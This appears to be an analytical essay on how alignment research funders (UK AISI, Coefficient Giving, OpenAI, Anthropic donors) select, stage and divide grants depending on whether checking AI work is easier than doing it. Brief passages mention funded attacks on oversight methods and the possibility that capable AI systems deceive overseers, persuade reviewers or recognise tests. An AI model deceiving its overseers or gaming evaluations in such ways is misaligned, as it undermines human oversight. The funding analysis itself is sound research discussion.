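UK AISI's Alignment Project used expert review. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that it received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and team, then asked for 101 full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60 projects from these. Between the two stages, applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, a panel independent of those sponsors made the final assessment.

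About seven in eight applicants were eliminated at the first stage, where they had 500 words to describe the problem and their approach. The published timetable allowed one week for this stage. If one person read each application for half an hour, it would take ten people working full time to finish in that time. Of the full proposals, 59% won an award.

At most 7.5% of applicants to the Alignment Project succeeded. If its reviewers were only as consistent as the NeurIPS committees, a second panel would have rejected between 63% and 89% of the 60 winners. The four weeks with a sponsor may have made the project's decisions more reliable than that.

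UK AISI could find out more by tracking the 41 proposals that reached the final stage but were not funded. Some of those teams will have found funding elsewhere, so their results could be compared with those of the funded teams. This may be the best chance for a while, because UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

Backing people with a good track record is a form of process-based evaluation. But a reputation in alignment theory consists largely of other people's opinions of that theory, so a sceptical funder learns more from someone's record in mathematics or engineering. Tests of research judgement have a similar weakness. MATS, an AI safety fellowship, gave one to about 394 applicants, and MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* examines whether the scores match its mentors' rankings. Even a close match would show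 only that the test predicts mentors' opinions, so following the fellows' later research would be more informative.

A funder that backs people should also give them time. Haining Wang writes that the clearest evidence that a funding rule produced more exceptional work comes from a scheme that tolerated failure over a long period.

Regranting means giving several people their own budgets and letting each decide alone. Suppose 20 of 100 theory proposals are sound. Three judges each recognise 30% of the sound ones and approve 10% of the unsound ones, and their judgements are independent. A panel that funds whatever at least two of them approve would support about 4 sound projects and 2 unsound ones. If each judge funds whatever they like, they would support about 13 sound projects and 22 unsound ones. Regranting is worthwhile if missing a good idea does much more harm than funding a bad one,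 and if bad projects mostly waste money rather than mislead developers.

The gain disappears if the judges all think alike, which is a concern when many donors owe their wealth to Anthropic. Some evidence suggests that individual judges choose differently from panels. At ARPA-E, a US agency for energy research, programme directors tend to fund proposals that divide reviewers, with no significant loss in short-term results. A compromise is to give each panel member one guaranteed choice, as the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has done since 2017. Haining Wang's results suggest that such choices do no better than a random draw, at least for conference papers.

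Prizes let a funder wait for the finished result before paying. They suit most research if the funder believes that checking work is easier than doing it, but a funder who doubts this can still offer a prize for an example that defeats an oversight method, since a correct report of a fault is easy to confirm. Their main drawback is that the money comes too late. A 10% chance of winning $1 million is worth $100,000 on average, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs $150,000 to do the work. Established companies would find it easier to compete for prizes.

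In a partial lottery, reviewers remove weak applications and the funder draws winners from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council does this in one of its schemes, and applicants favour it by about two to one. Some researchers would limit the draw to proposals near the funding line, where scores are least useful for telling them apart. A funder who believes checking is easier than doing would lose useful information by drawing more widely, since average scores beat a lottery in Haining Wang's study. For a funder who doubts it, the draw also creates two similar groups, one with money and one without, which can later be compared to see what the money achieved. But AI makes applications easy to write, so a funder would have to stop people from entering many times.

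### Work that is too easy or too hard to fault

Ordinary selection rules favour research that is easy to assess. The Alignment Project's criteria include clearly defined objectives, expected outcomes and tangible outputs. It normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. This suits an experiment better than a search for the right definition of a goal, which might produce nothing for a year. The criteria did not exclude theory, since the 60 projects include work in mathematics, learning theory and economics. But reviewers elsewhere tend to treat uncertainty as a defect, and renewal reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health appear to penalise researchers who change direction.

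Funders' preference for experiments over theory is partly reasonable. Suppose a funder receives 100 experimental proposals and 100 theoretical ones, and 20 of each are sound. If reviewers approve 80% of the sound experiments and 10% of the unsound ones, 67% of the experiments they approve are sound. If they approve 60% of the sound theory proposals and 40% of the unsound ones, only 27% of the theory proposals they approve are sound. A sound theory project then has to be worth about two and a half times as much as a sound experiment for the average grant in each group to be equally valuable.

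It may well be worth that much to a doubter, or to anyone who thinks theory has received too little money. But a funder that ranks both kinds of proposal in one list and funds from the top down will give theory almost nothing, whatever it believes about the premise. To avoid this, the funder can set a budget for each line of research before seeing any scores, then rank proposals only against others of the same kind.

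Doubters are more at risk of the opposite mistake, funding work because nobody can show that it is wrong. Suppose again that 20% of proposals are sound, and that reviewers never object to a sound one. If they find the flaw in 80% of unsound experiments, a proposal that draws no objection has a 56% chance of being sound. If they find the flaw in only 10% of unsound theories, the chance is 22%, barely above the original 20%. A doubter who expects reviewers to miss most flaws has to treat a lack of objections as weak evidence, even when the doubter likes the idea.

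Before awarding a grant, a funder can ask theorists to name a familiar system on which their concept ought to work and a result that would make them abandon it. Someone with no stake in the idea can check the outcome when the grant comes up for renewal. Some good theorists won't be able to answer at first, and a sensible funder could give them a small grant to look for such a test.

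## What the main funders back and how they can hedge over time

Few funders of alignment research have said whether they think checking AI work is easier than doing it. Their grants are still a bet on the answer, and some have explained part of their reasoning.

### What each funder is betting on

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives more to AI safety than any other charitable funder. In its $40 million call for proposals in 2025, Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 research areas as favourites. In several of these, it offered to fund attempts to make safety methods fail, for example by finding prompts that get past a model's training or attacking debate and other forms of oversight. Such failures are easy to confirm once found. It set a higher bar for three areas, including conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence.

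Open Philanthropy also wrote that many techniques that might make early transformative AI safe will probably fail as AI advances, partly because a capable enough system could deceive its overseers. Despite this doubt that people could keep judging AI, it preferred research that people can judge now. The reason may be that it lacked evaluators for other research, since it admitted that its list favored fields its staff knew.

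According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its giving to technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Chief executive Alexander Berger writes that Coefficient is spreading its bets and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. In 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, more than all its technical safety giving in 2025. Resolution plans to automate much of its research, so the grant will do most good if people can tell which of the AI's results are sound. The grant could also be useful if checking is hard, because Resolution would count finding "obstacles showing why alignment is hard" as a success.

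The Alignment Project gave about £27 million to 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each. Some of these rely much more than others on the premise that checking AI work is easier than doing it. UK AISI describes one from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in which one part of an AI system proposes hypotheses and another part checks them. In another, Stanford researchers are developing a training method whose outcome people could predict, which would leave less to judge afterwards. UK AISI had planned a second round for summer 2026 but later said one was unlikely, though it still expects to offer other academic grants.

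OpenAI contributed $7.5 million of this money, about a fifth of the total, as an explicit hedge against the failure of its preferred methods. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company devotes much of its own alignment effort to methods meant to keep pace with AI's abilities. It wants outsiders to do "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale".

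OpenAI left the choice of projects to the existing selection process. That protects the researchers' independence, but it also means OpenAI didn't make sure the projects were uncorrelated with its own work. A funder who wanted a stricter hedge could ask whether each project would still be useful if AI-assisted oversight failed.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has far more money but has said much less about alignment. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor expects it to invest at least $1 billion over a year in four programmes: life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and communities. Taylor gives no figure for AI model safety, one of three areas within AI resilience. That area covers independent testing, industry standards and foundational research, which could suit either side of the dispute.

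The foundation's health programme comes closest to the premise. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, observe that AI has begun to add new knowledge in fields, such as parts of mathematics, where people can verify a breakthrough without collecting new data. They expect many advances against disease to need more observations, so the foundation is paying more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The same reasoning would favour funding alignment experiments with known answers before more AI-written research.

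Checking costs money even in mathematics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation have committed $15 million in funding and resources for mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025, roughly $29 million of it for work on AI. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. These measures would be useful even if nobody could check AI-written research, so they appeal to people who doubt that checking is easy, but people who believe it is easy can also have good reasons to want them.

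### One large funder

Coefficient made roughly $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025, including grants for policy and training, while the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million. Coefficient expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures alone, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Good Ventures, its main backer, is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

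When one funder supplies most of the money, its mistakes affect the whole field. Suppose each funder divides its budget according to its own estimate of the probability that checking is easy, and these estimates are typically off by 20 percentage points. With ten equal funders whose errors are independent, the field's overall split would typically be off by about 6 points. If one funder supplied 60% of the money and nine shared the rest, the split would typically be off by about 12 points.

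Coefficient Giving has acknowledged the problem. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it asked other funders to join the field, partly so that they could support work that Good Ventures is badly placed to fund. Many organisations that might scrutinise Coefficient's choices also depend on its money. The publication Transformer, for example, gets most of its funding from Coefficient.

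### Money from Anthropic

Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 could bring in many new donors. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of money, valued here at share prices from the first days of trading:

- The company has put shares worth about $74 billion into a Public Benefit Fund.
- Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, and the company would add about $53 billion in matching shares.
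- The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price.

The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and Anthropic hasn't announced when its fund will start paying out. Nobody knows how much of the money will go to alignment, but a small fraction would change the field. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. One per cent of that would be two and a half times what Coefficient gave to technical AI safety in 2025.

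The main criticism is that these donors will share Anthropic's assumptions and avoid its critics. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes a forum user's prediction that they will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". According to the article, groups such as PauseAI and MIRI, which want to stop the development of more powerful AI, will probably receive little. It adds that many of the people who monitor Anthropic from outside already share its staff's worldview. Coefficient isn't wholly separate from the company, since Moskovitz was an early investor. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit last year to avoid profiting personally.

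People with Anthropic shares have different priorities. About half of the company's 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme, and charities working on causes from global health to animal welfare hope for their support. At least one co-founder plans to give to a savings scheme for American children. Employees have also donated to politicians who want to regulate AI, and more than 1,000 people at the leading AI companies signed the open letter about pacing AI development.

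This reply is only partly convincing, because someone who gives everything to malaria charities adds no variety to alignment funding. The employees who do fund alignment add variety only if they disagree about whether checking AI work is easier than doing it. Suppose there are again ten equal funders, but their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they work together and read the same things. The field's split would typically be off by about 15 points, more than the 12 in the example with one dominant funder and nine independent ones. The employees would also have to choose for themselves, because if most of them ask Coefficient where to give, they will add money to the field but no independent judgement.

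One advantage of tying safety budgets to the value of AI companies is that if AI advances quickly, the shares will probably rise and donors will have more to spend when the danger is greatest. But if governments agreed to halt AI development, the shares would probably fall, so a group that campaigns for a halt and relies on Anthropic donors would probably lose income if it succeeded. Such groups need some donors whose wealth comes from elsewhere.

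### Paying in stages

A funder who expects to learn more about checking AI work can commit some money now and release the rest later. Coefficient's grant to Resolution is split this way, with a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". Resolution can recruit and plan ahead, while Coefficient holds back about a third of the money in case Resolution grows more slowly than hoped.

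These conditions show whether Resolution can use the money, but not whether people can judge what its AI systems produce. Resolution might need more computing power because automated theory is working well, or because its AI systems are producing valid but irrelevant proofs.

Coefficient had good reasons not to make the grant depend on research findings. It confirmed the grant only six weeks after the first conversation, and agreeing on what counts as progress in alignment theory could have taken much longer. Such a condition would also have given Resolution a reason to report success. The next funder will be in a better position, because Resolution plans to raise larger sums only after it has shown that partly automated research works. That funder could ask outsiders to test the claim before giving money.

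The more a funder expects to learn, the more it should hold back. In the earlier example, a study that is right 80% of the time would either raise the funder's confidence that checking is easy from 70% to 90% or lower it to 37%. Under logarithmic returns, research for the easy case should therefore get at least 37% of the budget whatever the study finds, and research for the hard case at least 10%. The funder can spend that 47% immediately and hold back the other 53%. If the study were right only 60% of the time, its result would change the funder's confidence much less, and holding back 17% would be enough.

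Small first grants are another way to stage funding, and they suit work that nobody can evaluate yet. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a summer programme that became MATS, the AI safety fellowship. The first official MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and the programme now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year. But it took years to find out that MATS worked, and a funder may not have that long.

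### Results that should move money

The table lists proposed results that funders could agree to act on, with a reason for caution about each. The results cover different strands of research because checking AI work may be easy in some and hard in others.

| Result | Where money should move | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers with AI help catch at least 90% of planted flaws in conceptual alignment papers and pass most sound ones, even when the AI author has learned to persuade them | Towards AI-assisted review and automated research | Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones |
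| Reviewers catch as many flaws in work by new models as they did in work by the two previous generations | Towards automated research | New models may recognise the test |
| As training continues, reviewers approve more of a model's research while people who know the answers find it getting worse | Towards theory that people do themselves, and towards slowing development | Better reviewers might not be fooled |
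| A developer relies on approved safety research, and outsiders later find a serious flaw that the reviewers could have seen | Towards slowing development | One case may reflect careless reviewers |
| A theory correctly predicts how a new kind of model will behave before anyone runs the experiment | Towards that theory | The prediction may have been easy |
| A concept fails a test that its author chose in advance | Away from that concept | The author may have chosen a poor test |

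How much money a funder should move after a new result depends on how much more likely that result is if checking is easy than if it is hard, or the reverse. A funder who is 70% confident that checking is easy should become 87.5% confident after a result that is three times as likely if checking is easy, and about 44% confident after one that is three times as likely if checking is hard. Funders shouldn't move any money because of a result that is almost equally likely in both cases, however impressive it is.

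Thresholds also tempt people to game them. If $52 million depended on reviewers catching 90% of planted flaws, a grantee would have a strong reason to make the flaws obvious. Someone with no stake in the grant should write the test and keep it secret until it is given. The funder could also shift money gradually as the score changes, so that 89% has nearly the same effect as 91%.

Researchers have a reason to avoid running an experiment if a negative result would end their salaries. A funder can promise a team a year's pay after any honest negative result and make only the larger sums for expansion depend on the result.

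### If AI arrives in 2027, or in 2040

Staging takes time, and forecasters disagree about how much is left. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only even odds of this before 2029. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration did the most to change their minds.

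Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. The two dates are for different milestones, and companies could automate AI research long before all other work. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives a better comparison. Erdil puts about a 20% chance on an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. They mainly disagree about whether AI can keep making AI research more efficient when the supply of computing power is fixed.

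A five-year theory grant that starts in early 2027 would be at most a fifth complete if AI takes over research that year. AI might finish the work, but people would then have to judge it, and a doubter expects them to do that badly. If Erdil's median is right, the grant would end with eight years left to use the results.

A funder can make such a grant without being sure of the later date. Suppose a five-year project is worth three times as much as a one-year project if it finishes in time and nothing if it doesn't, while the one-year project is useful either way. The five-year project is the better choice if it has more than a one-in-three chance of finishing in time. A funder who thinks the early date is 60% likely should still fund it, because that leaves a 40% chance that it finishes in time.

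Lifland and colleagues urge companies to pause or pace development. A slowdown would make theory more valuable by giving it more time to produce results. If governance grants raised the chance of having five more years from 40% to 50%, they would also raise the expected value of every theory grant that needs five years by a quarter.

Reserves lose their value quickly as the early date becomes more likely. The table uses the earlier example of the funder waiting for the 80% reliable study. The assumption is that any money the funder still holds when AI passes human experts does no good.

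| Chance that AI passes human experts before the study reports | Best share of the budget to hold back |
|---|---|
| 0% | 53% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 37.5% or more | Nothing |

If the study takes two years, a funder who shares Erdil's view should hold back about a quarter of the budget, and one who shares Kokotajlo's should spend everything now. If the study takes one year and the risk is spread evenly over time, the first funder should hold back about 38%, so it is worth paying to speed up the study. These figures assume that late money is useless. Some of it might still be useful, which would justify a somewhat larger reserve.

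Much of the new money may arrive late. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the co-founders may have to wait until November for theirs. One of the simplest extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues has a superhuman AI researcher arriving in July or September. If that is right, most of the founders' money won't be available when developers decide whether to trust the first such systems. Funders who have cash today would have to pay for research during that period.

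If the 2040 date is right, larger budgets will be available for over a decade, so money spent now matters most where later money can't make up for a late start. Training people and learning to recognise good concepts are the best candidates, since both take years and later work builds on them.

Coefficient Giving has started to plan for the early date. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes larger grants, faster decisions and an effort called Project Tailwind to encourage ambitious new organisations. Coefficient's staff have also spent more time starting projects that nobody had applied to run. This takes far more staff time per dollar, so Coefficient closed its open call for technical proposals. Closing it is reasonable if AI researchers are obsolete by the end of 2027, but it leaves people with unfamiliar ideas one less place to apply. That will matter more if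 the date is later, or if Coefficient's staff are wrong about whether checking AI work is easier than doing it.

### Dividing the work

Funders who disagree don't each need a balanced set of grants. Suppose one funder is 80% confident that checking is easy, another is 20% confident, and each has $50 million. If each splits its money according to its confidence, research for the easy case and research for the hard case get $50 million each. The totals are the same if the first funder supports only research for the easy case and the second supports only research for the hard case, and each then needs to hire experts in only one kind of work.

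Funders can also divide the work according to who is able to fund it. METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Donors with Anthropic shares could pay for theory and training, so that other donors have more money for outside evaluators and campaigns to slow AI development. Private foundations in the United States can't pay for election campaigns, but individual donors can.

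Some spending cancels out. If the believer pays $5 million to campaign for a licensing law and the doubter pays $5 million to campaign against it, the two campaigns may achieve nothing. Part of their disagreement is probably about whether regulators could judge a safety argument, so they could spend the $10 million on testing that instead, and campaign afterwards if they still disagree.

When funders each try to correct the field's total, their spending can also stay the same after new evidence changes their minds. Suppose a study that is right 80% of the time finds that checking is easy. The believer's confidence rises to 94% and the doubter's rises to 50%. The believer already gives everything to research for the easy case and has nothing left to move. The doubter now wants an even split, but the field already has $50 million on each side, so the doubter moves nothing either.

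To avoid this, they could agree before the study that each will divide its budget according to its own confidence, whatever the other does. If the study found that checking is easy, the believer would give 94% to research for the easy case and the doubter 50%, which together would be 72% of their combined money. If the study found that checking is hard, research for the easy case would get 28%. They could still specialise by letting each other's staff choose the grants, so the doubter would give the believer's experts $25 million to spend on oversight.
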